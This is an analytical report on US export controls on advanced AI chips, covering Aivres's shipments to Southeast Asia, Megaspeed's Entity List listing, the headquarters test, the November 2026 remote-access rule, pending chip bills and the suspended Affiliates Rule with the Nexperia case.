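By the New York Times's count, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of goods to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, an average of roughly $240 million a month. Computers containing Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, made up more than $3 billion of this.

The newspaper analysed the shipments with ImportGenius, a trade-data company. Such records typically list the sender, the recipient, a description of the goods and their declared value, so they are good evidence that Aivres sent the machines and of who first received them. *CBS* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's account of later reporting on the case, names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani, two providers of AI computing in Malaysia.

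Shipping records do not show who uses a server after delivery or whether someone later moves it to another country. According to Asia Times, the New York Times concluded that the machines ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. The newspaper must have based that conclusion mainly on its other evidence, which included supply contracts, corporate documents, site visits in three regions, and interviews with more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts.

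IANS goes further and reports that the goods were diverted to China after they reached Southeast Asia. The Asia Times account of the same investigation supports only the narrower claim that Chinese companies were customers for the computing power, which a company in Beijing can rent while the server stays in Malaysia.

An earlier sale shows how easily a Chinese company's use of chips abroad can be confused with the shipment of chips to China. According to PC Gamer, the Wall Street Journal in November 2025 traced 32 racks of Nvidia servers that Aivres had sold to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Each rack held 72 Blackwell chips, or 2,304 in all. PC Gamer wrote that the chips "made their way to China", and Asia Times also described Aivres servers being diverted there. But Tom's Hardware reports that a company in Jakarta was operating them and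 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up developing AI for finance and health, had gained access to them. Lawyers considered the arrangement entirely legal. The Tom's Hardware account is more detailed and more convincing, since INF Tech would not have needed a machine in Jakarta if the racks had gone to Shanghai.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told the New York Times that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with US export rules. Asia Times printed no reply from Inspur or Aivres.

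### Conflicting accounts of who owns Aivres

Aivres does not publish its ownership structure, and the press has described it in at least four ways.

Inspur Electronic reported in a 2023 filing that it owned all of Aivres. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Inspur held 33 percent of Aivres in November 2025. PC Gamer, citing the same Journal article, says the one-third stake is in Aivres's parent company.

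PC Gamer's version fits the filing better than Asia Times's. Inspur Group owns about a third of Inspur Electronic, which owned all of Aivres in 2023. If those holdings had not changed, the 33 percent would be Inspur Group's indirect economic share in Aivres, held through Inspur Electronic. Asia Times probably left out Inspur Electronic.

The holdings may well have changed. A columnist on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, quoted by Asia Times, says Aivres later became a sister company of Inspur Electronic. That would explain why Aivres disappeared from the annual report, but the columnist cites no record of a transfer. Other Chinese commentators say China Greatwall Technology, a company owned by the central government, now fully controls Aivres, but they have no official announcement to support this.

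The 2023 filing is the best evidence, and it is three years old. Nothing published since then establishes who owns Aivres today.

Under the Affiliates Rule the answer would not matter, because Aivres is an American company. It would matter a great deal if BIS extended the rule to American companies, or if Aivres were incorporated in, say, Singapore:

| Who owns Aivres | Result if Aivres were a foreign company and the rule were in force |
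|---|---|
| Inspur Electronic owns all of it | Restricted, because BIS has named Inspur Electronic |
| Inspur Group directly owns 33 percent | Unrestricted, unless other restricted owners hold at least 17 percent |
| It is a sister company of Inspur Electronic | Restricted if Inspur Group owns at least half |
| China Greatwall owns all of it | Unrestricted, because China Greatwall is not on the Entity List |

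Removing the American exemption might therefore not cover Aivres. If the group has moved the company to China Greatwall, or does so later, Aivres would have no listed owner for the rule to apply to.

The Eastmoney columnist argued that curbs on Aivres could not hurt Inspur Electronic's shares because Aivres was no longer its subsidiary. But the shares fell 3.8 percent the day after the New York Times article. Investors may have thought the businesses were still connected, or they may simply have feared more sanctions on Inspur. One day's price is weak evidence of a connection.

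### Down the chain from Inspur Group

Inspur Group held about a third of Inspur Electronic. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force when BIS listed Inspur Group, it would not have covered Inspur Electronic or its subsidiaries unless other restricted shareholders had brought the combined stake in Inspur Electronic to at least 50 percent.

This result is awkward for the rule because, for two years, Inspur's main server business could have kept buying anything that did not need a licence for another reason, just as it could under the legally distinct standard. The stake would still have been a red flag, but Inspur Electronic is publicly traded, so an exporter could easily have found the percentage and documented that it was too small for the rule to apply.

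BIS solved the problem by naming Inspur Electronic in March 2025. The notice called all six companies "subsidiaries" of Inspur Group without giving any percentages. BIS evidently considered Inspur Electronic part of the group, which seems right, since the company bears the group's name and worked on its supercomputers. It would not have counted as part of the group under the Affiliates Rule's ownership test.

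Once BIS had named Inspur Electronic, the rule would have covered every foreign company that Inspur Electronic at least half owned, including any it set up later, and BIS would not have needed to find and list each one.

The rule would still not have applied to Aivres. If Aivres had set up its own company in Malaysia, it would have been unclear to exporters whether restrictions pass through an American company to its foreign subsidiary.

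### How the American exemption works in practice

Nvidia's sale of chips to Aivres, an American company in California, is not an export because it takes place inside the United States. Aivres then builds the chips into servers and ships them to a buyer abroad, for example in Malaysia. That shipment is an export, and whether it needs a licence depends on the goods, the destination, the buyer and the use.

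The seller's shareholders are not on that list. Under the Affiliates Rule, Aivres would have had to check who owned Megaspeed, but Aivres's own ownership would not have made a licence necessary for Megaspeed's purchases. The rule is aimed at listed companies that obtain American goods for themselves and does not address a listed company's American affiliate that supplies others.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Aivres must obey US export law like any other American company, so it would need a licence to ship Blackwell servers to Inspur in China. American investigators can demand its records and prosecutors can charge its managers, which is far harder with a company in Shandong. BIS also has less reason to fear diversion inside the United States than outside it.

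But a listed group can benefit from an American company without receiving chips from it. On the 2023 shareholdings, the profits from Aivres's $5.6 billion of sales would go to Inspur Electronic. Aivres can also keep customers like ByteDance and Alibaba within the group while Inspur is cut off at home. The Eastmoney columnist wrote that Aivres had given Inspur time to move from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones. If he is right, Aivres was helping the targeted project, even though every sale could still have been lawful.

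The case prompted federal investigations, according to OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. That entry is weak evidence that Aivres itself is under investigation. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, the US government had not accused Aivres of wrongdoing.

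### Megaspeed's origin and purchases

Megaspeed began as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company partly backed by state investors. APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* dates the unit to 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed split from 7Road that year and set up a Malaysian subsidiary that soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of top-end Nvidia hardware.

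According to ImportGenius records that the newspaper obtained, a sanctioned Chinese company's American branch supplied most of this hardware. APH Networks identifies the seller as Aivres. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday found two employees there. This is less suspicious than the unfinished office at New Matrix's listed address, because a cloud company's machines and technicians may be elsewhere, but two employees are few for a buyer on this scale.

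C4ADS (2026) puts Megaspeed's total imports at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025, and notes that Bloomberg and the New York Times have called it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. The period starts before Megaspeed's split from 7Road, so the total may include purchases Megaspeed made as a 7Road unit. Adding the $4.6 billion to the $5.6 billion that Aivres exported could double-count machines that Aivres sold to Megaspeed.

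C4ADS, a group that specialises in corporate records, also studied who owns Megaspeed. It found "a web of ultimate beneficial owners", meaning the people who ultimately benefit from the shares, who "may have ties" to China. This cautious finding doesn't establish that a Chinese company controls Megaspeed, much less that companies on the Entity List own half of it.

### Two years from suspicion to listing

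On 17 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of their investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises it:

- In 2024 Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
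- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, who was then its chief executive.
- The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Investigators have been examining both Megaspeed's ownership and the suspected smuggling, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Ownership matters even without the Affiliates Rule, because a separate rule depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

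BIS still had not listed Megaspeed on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). It did so on 23 November, 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. By then the case had become a political scandal. Jensen Huang had briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, and Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a law that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on a listing.

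Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, saying that other departments had pushed for the listing but "Commerce had the pen". Formally, Commerce could not have blocked the listing alone, because additions need only a majority of the End-User Review Committee. If Bessent's account is fair, either Commerce can delay listings because it chairs the committee and writes its rules, or the other departments never forced a vote. President Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China.

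Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws. It also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025, that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, and that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the investigations were continuing. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion had happened. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company.

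### What the listing covers

BIS named seven companies:

- In Singapore, it listed Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions.
- In Malaysia, it listed Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. ("PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, so an exporter should check where this one really operates.)
- In Thailand, it listed Megaspeed (Thailand).

The entries require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. They also list "7Road International" as an alias of the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies. The alias does not restrict the Chinese gaming company 7Road, because it is only another name for the listed companies, but the similarity should make an exporter look more closely.

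Reuters reported that Apex is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which the BIS notice does not mention. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues. BIS listed only the affiliate, and its restrictions do not pass up to the parent. This is the reverse of the Inspur case, where BIS listed a parent and left an affiliate free to buy.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, because Nvidia's chips are made abroad and BIS had left out the footnote it often uses to bring foreign-made goods under a listing. BIS disagreed, and its spokesman said it was now unlawful to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever it was made. A Commerce official explained that other rules already give BIS authority over such chips.

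BIS's explanation answers McGuire's point for advanced AI chips, if those other rules reach as far as BIS says. The explanation does not cover foreign-made goods outside those rules, such as ordinary networking equipment with little American content. The footnote might have brought some of those goods under US control, and it would have avoided the argument.

### Megaspeed under the fifty-percent test

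If the Affiliates Rule had been in force before the listing, a seller would have had to find out whether restricted companies owned at least half of Megaspeed. None of the reporting identifies a shareholder on the Entity List. Even if 7Road had kept all the shares, the rule would have applied only if 7Road, or owners holding at least half of it, were restricted. Chinese ownership alone does not trigger the rule, nor does money from Chinese state investors that BIS has not listed.

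A careful exporter could have found many warning signs, including Megaspeed's past connection to a gaming company and a purchasing budget out of proportion to its history. But none suggested that Megaspeed had a restricted shareholder, so Red Flag 29 would not have applied.

If the Affiliates Rule returns on 10 January 2027, it will also cover foreign companies in which the seven listed companies own at least half the shares.

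The rule would not cover the people C4ADS describes as Megaspeed's owners. They could set up another cloud company and hold its shares themselves. Because Megaspeed would own none of it, the fifty-percent rule would not apply, even if the new company hired the same staff and served the same customers. BIS would have to notice the company and list it by name, which took about two years with Megaspeed.

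### RiCloud AI and the whisky importer

Two days after BIS filed the Megaspeed listing, *CBS News' 2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers, Aivres and the San Jose data-centre company RiCloud AI, had Chinese owners. C4ADS did the analysis at CBS's request, according to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026).

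RiCloud belongs to Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, a Shenzhen-based company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Faisal reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after incorporating. It later rose to "preferred" status, which gives it priority access to Nvidia's chips, software and support. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as American sales, so its revenue by country would not show that the buyer is Chinese-owned.

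CBS pointed out that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college. This is weak evidence, because a person's education does not show where a company's servers go.

RiCloud's biggest reported deal is a better reason for concern. This year it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky, for $120 million. Deutscher notes that the importer made a profit of only $609,000 last year, so the lease is worth almost 200 times that. The company may have found investors and moved into a new business, but a supplier should still ask who will pay for the servers and who will use them.

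The Affiliates Rule would not stop RiCloud from buying, both because it is an American company and because none of the accounts describes its parent, Yuxing, as being on the Entity List. Abolishing the American exemption could bring Aivres under the rule, if Inspur Electronic still owns it, but RiCloud would remain outside the rule unless BIS also listed Yuxing.

Kommersant notes that the American authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation. CBS also examined Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a Californian businessman whom prosecutors recently charged with smuggling GPUs to China. Topmost calls itself an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker and Nvidia partner, on its website. In October 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client, and said it had itself reported that client to the authorities. The charges against the businessman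 do not concern Aivres or RiCloud, and no coverage up to early December 2026 reports BIS listing or prosecutors charging either company.

On 4 December, CBS News reported in *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* that the Chinese government owns part of another Nvidia partner, in Southeast Asia, and that the company works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. As a foreign company, it could fall under the Affiliates Rule. But doing business with listed companies does not count towards the 50 percent, and a government stake counts only if the body holding it is itself restricted.

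## Rules that follow headquarters and computing use

BIS already requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, even if the company is in Malaysia or Germany. This requirement does not depend on the Entity List or on a 50 percent shareholding. Until recently, a Chinese developer could lawfully avoid it by renting chips that another company owned abroad. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chips that data centres would use for large rentals of this kind.

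### A test without names

BIS's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going. A shipment to Shanghai needed a licence, but a shipment to a Shanghai company's German subsidiary generally did not. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, introduced the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The test applies to companies from Macau and from "Country Group D:5", the countries under US arms embargoes, including China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

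A Chinese AI company could register a Malaysian subsidiary on Monday and order servers through it on Tuesday. To restrict the subsidiary through the Entity List, the End-User Review Committee would have to learn of the subsidiary, vote to list it and publish its name. Under the headquarters test, the seller needs a licence for that first order, and nobody has to find that the subsidiary or its parent did anything wrong.

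Because these rules depend on where a company is headquartered, many of the substitutions that got around the Entity List don't work for buying AI chips. Nettrix and Sugon are both headquartered in China, so it makes no difference which of them places the order. Selling a subsidiary to another Chinese company wouldn't help a Chinese group either.

The headquarters test also covers many more companies than a list does. A Chinese retailer's office in Singapore needs a licence for the same chips as a Chinese military contractor, and BIS can tell the two apart only by examining their applications.

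The headquarters test would be harder to apply to Megaspeed. C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China, but the test depends on where a parent company has its headquarters, and an individual shareholder may not count as a parent company. The test also applies only outside the United States, so Aivres and RiCloud could buy chips in California regardless of who owned the two companies.

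### Did the May 2026 guidance change the law?

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. BIS also moved the older headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the same part of the regulations as the new worldwide requirement. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, which gave exporters reason to wonder whether it had stopped enforcing the headquarters test as well.

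BIS wrote in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) that the headquarters test still applied everywhere outside the United States. The decision not to enforce the worldwide requirement helped only buyers that the test did not cover.

Legally, this restated a requirement that had existed since 2023. The law firms Baker McKenzie and Greenberg Traurig took the same view in *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* and *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, respectively. A BIS spokesperson also told Quartz this (Tolomia, 2026).

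The press treated it as a change. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relayed one source's estimate to the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had probably bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* was more careful, reporting that such sales might have gone on for almost a year and that the number of chips was unclear.

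The guidance probably changed how some exporters behaved, although it did not change the law. A seller who believed that BIS had dropped the test may have shipped without a licence, but could not reasonably do so after 31 May. One anonymous estimate is not enough to establish how many chips were involved.

BIS told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing chips they had already received. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this as including chips that lacked a valid licence. BIS offered no such relief to the companies that had shipped the chips, and referred readers to its procedure for self-reporting violations.

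### What the Affiliates Rule adds, by type of goods

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule does not affect the headquarters test, because BIS suspended only the amendments that rule had made, as the Federal Register notice shows. If the rule returns, its effect on a Chinese buyer will depend on what the buyer wants to purchase. The table assumes that a listed company owns at least half of the buyer, that BIS has not named the buyer itself, and that the owner's entry covers every item subject to the EAR with a presumption of denial.

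| Item | Without the Affiliates Rule | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell processor | The seller needs a licence because of the buyer's headquarters or parent | Little, since the sale already needs a licence |
| Nvidia H200 processor | The seller needs a licence, but BIS reviews qualifying sales to China case by case | A presumption of denial because of the owner |
| High-bandwidth memory | The seller needs a licence to ship it to China | A licence requirement for the group's half-owned factories in other countries |
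| Basic equipment for a plant making older chips | Often no licence | A licence requirement, which can extend to foreign-made machines if the owner's entry has the right footnote |
| Office laptops and ordinary network switches | Usually no licence | A licence requirement |
| Standard connectors, capacitors and engineering software | Usually no licence | A licence requirement |

The H200 is a partial exception to this pattern. BIS (2026) allows case-by-case review only for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The Affiliates Rule would make approval much less likely for a subsidiary of a listed company.

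The row on memory reflects the different products that the two rules cover. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. But the headquarters test, as BIS described it in May 2026, covers processors and the computers containing them, and does not mention memory sold separately.

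If the owner's entry covered only items on the Commerce Control List, the connectors and other goods not on that list would still need no licence. If the entry were broader, the rule would restrict nearly everything American the subsidiary wanted to buy.

The Affiliates Rule therefore matters more to a chipmaker than to an AI developer. A chip plant depends on a steady supply of parts, chemicals, software and ordinary tools, many of which need a licence only if the buyer is restricted. An AI developer mainly needs advanced processors, which a company headquartered in China already needs a licence to buy.

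### Renting chips instead of buying them

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. It confirmed this position in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. BIS did not treat renting out a server as an export, because the customer receives the results of the calculations while the chip stays with its owner.

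A company on the Entity List could rent computing power under its own name, without setting up another company. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the listed Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek gained access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

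The clearest recent example is INF Tech's access to the roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that Aivres had sold to Indosat in Jakarta. INF Tech told the Wall Street Journal that it complied with US export controls and did no military research.

None of the rules then in force clearly prohibited the arrangement. Aivres was an American company, Indosat was Indonesian, and INF Tech did not receive any hardware. The most doubtful point was which company counted as Indosat's ultimate parent. Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison own equal shares of the holding company that controls Indosat, and BIS's May 2026 guidance does not explain how to identify the ultimate parent of a company with two equal owners.

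The Affiliates Rule would not have stopped INF Tech either, even if a listed company had owned all of it. The rule would have restricted sales to INF Tech, but INF Tech bought no chips.

In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had tried to evade export controls by buying chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, and was also seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there. The official would not say whether DeepSeek had succeeded and gave no details of the shell companies.

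DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips, not the more tightly restricted H100. This does not rule out the official's claim, because a company can train one model on lawful chips while looking for others. But an anonymous claim about attempts, without names or dates, is weak evidence that DeepSeek obtained any chips this way.

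The two parts of the allegation also had different legal consequences. The headquarters test required a licence to supply chips to a Malaysian shell company owned by DeepSeek, but if DeepSeek rented time from an independent Malaysian data centre, its use of the chips generally did not require their seller to get a licence.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule effective 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it has knowledge that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. It describes the rule as a "logical extension" of the headquarters test.

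"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. The following figures use Nvidia's published speeds:

- An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. About 760 of these chips reach the threshold.
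- A Blackwell chip in the 72-chip rack performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 40,000. A rack has a TPP of 2.88 million, so four racks are below the threshold and five are above it.
- If INF Tech had the use of all 32 racks in Jakarta, it had about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold.

In its December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. Those chips have roughly the same TPP as the H200, so the cluster had about 32 million TPP. At the same efficiency, a developer who stayed just below the new threshold of 12 million TPP could have trained V3 in about five months. The rule would therefore slow a training run of that size at a single data centre but not prevent it, though the largest models need far more computing power.

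BIS anticipated that an operator might split its machines between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law-firm briefing, explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and work as one system over a network. The rule also applies however little American content a product has, so putting a covered chip into a foreign-made server does not exempt the chip.

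The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the data centre's current owner had no part in the original sale.

Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this threat because the chips had already arrived and their use had not changed, so there was no new export or transfer to license. An operator that needs newer chips every few years would still have a strong reason to comply.

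The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the end user. BIS chose these countries because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. However, a company like RiCloud, which is in California but has a Chinese parent, would still need a licence under the headquarters test to send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia.

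A repeat of the Indosat sale would now need a licence because the chips would be going to Indonesia. If the seller knew about INF Tech, the sale would also need a licence because of the customer. The Indonesia requirement is likely to be the more effective control, since it lets BIS examine the deal even if the seller knows nothing about the data centre's future tenants.

### Early reactions and remaining gaps

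John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called the rule "an important step" in a statement titled *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Wiley judged that BIS had materially narrowed its old position on cloud computing but had not abandoned it.

BIS distanced itself from the rule, announcing in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. This is an odd statement for an agency to make about its own regulation, and it fits the public dispute between the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries over Megaspeed.

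The main legal objection so far is to the assertions BIS made, along with the new rule, about whether earlier data-centre deals involving Chinese customers were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable" and advises companies to consider raising their concerns during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. Operators have a fair argument that they relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

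Several ways of renting chips remain:

- **American data centres.** The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A server that stays in Virginia goes through neither, even if the customer is in Shanghai.
- **Several small contracts.** A developer could rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. This is awkward for training one large model, since connecting the sites might make them "linked", but it would work well for running a finished model or for many small experiments.
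- **Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees. A social media company may use the same kinds of chips to train a language model, so a data centre would need to check what its customer was doing with them.
- **False customers.** A shell company that rents servers needs no warehouse and receives no deliveries, so an inspector has less to find than at New Matrix's unfinished office.

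BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China or another D:5 country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This may expose some shell companies, but opaque registers and nominee shareholders again make owners hard to identify.

A founder can also move the company's headquarters. Manus, a developer of AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. If another developer did the same, creating a new Singaporean parent company and bringing its leading engineers, and the move was real, neither the company nor its ultimate parent would have its headquarters in China. The headquarters test would then no longer apply, and neither would the remote-access threshold. Chips going to Singapore would still need a licence because of the destination, but that requirement would not apply in Japan.

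A company that moves its headquarters out of China might keep the same people and project, and its founders might still have investors, customers or family in China. But a company that has really moved is subject to another country's laws and is harder for Beijing to direct, so the US government might reasonably worry about it less. The difficult cases are companies that move their registered office and a few executives while most of the engineers stay in China. BIS's May 2026 guidance does not define "headquartered", so an exporter would have to decide whether such a move was enough.

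### Where the two bills stand

Neither the Remote Access Security Act nor the Chip Security Act had become law by 4 December 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over the rental itself. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, does not explicitly address remote access. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet. BIS could then regulate remote use of the server in Virginia, and of chips that reached a foreign data centre years ago.

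The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has not passed it as a separate bill. McCormick's remote-access language has instead gone into the AI Overwatch Act, which would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This would help detect smuggling from Malaysia to China, but it would have done little about INF Tech, because the machines in Jakarta were where their owner had said they would be.

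Congressional leaders plan to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include the measures and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The measures therefore have good prospects, but last year Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have a similar chip measure removed from the defence bill.

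Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that restricting remote access would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in rival countries. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud companies would need to check customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions, particularly when a customer may have ties to China.

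## Six weeks in force, then suspended in a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. The United States then suspended it as part of a trade deal in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. The rule had little time to change trade, and most of the public evidence about its effects concerns one company, the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia.

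### Trade under the rule

Because the rule took effect at once, a supplier with an order from a half-owned affiliate in China had to stop the sale unless the goods were already on their way or the temporary licence covered it. Much of the US government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November, so the supplier was unlikely to get a new licence quickly. There is no public count of the shipments exporters held back.

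Joint ventures with an unrestricted American or allied partner had more protection. The temporary licence was still valid when the rule was suspended, so they could generally keep buying for the whole six weeks. Some suppliers may have paused sales anyway while they checked who owned their customers.

Nexperia had no such partner. It employs about 14,000 people and makes legacy chips, simple components such as transistors that car makers buy in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech acquired it in 2019 and owns it through a Hong Kong subsidiary, Yuching. BIS listed Wingtech in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule covered Nexperia from the day it took effect. Nexperia acknowledged this at the time, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025).

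The temporary licence covered only part of Nexperia's business. It let American suppliers export to the Netherlands, where the company has its head office, and to Germany and Britain, where it makes most of its silicon wafers. Suppliers still needed separate licences to export to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where Nexperia cuts the wafers into chips, packages them and tests them.

### How far the rule caused the Nexperia dispute

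On 30 September 2025, the day after the rule took effect, Vincent Karremans, then the Dutch economic affairs minister, intervened at Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law. His order let him block, for up to a year, decisions that could damage the company's production capacity or knowledge. He did not take over the company or stop normal production.

The next day, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the company. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. It also appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

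The Dutch government has consistently said that Zhang's conduct was the reason for the order. In a letter to parliament on 14 October, Karremans said that Zhang had been improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*). Karremans added that he had not consulted any other country before acting. Two members of parliament then asked him to rule out American influence (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He answered that the US authorities had played no part in his decision, and that earlier talks with them had mainly concerned Dutch worries about how the Affiliates Rule would affect Nexperia.

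His dates are consistent with this account. According to the timeline in Karremans (2025), *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, the ministry received the first reports about Zhang on 18 September, and the minister decided in principle on 25 September, four days before the rule appeared. He told Washington about the order on 30 September because of the rule's likely effect on the company.

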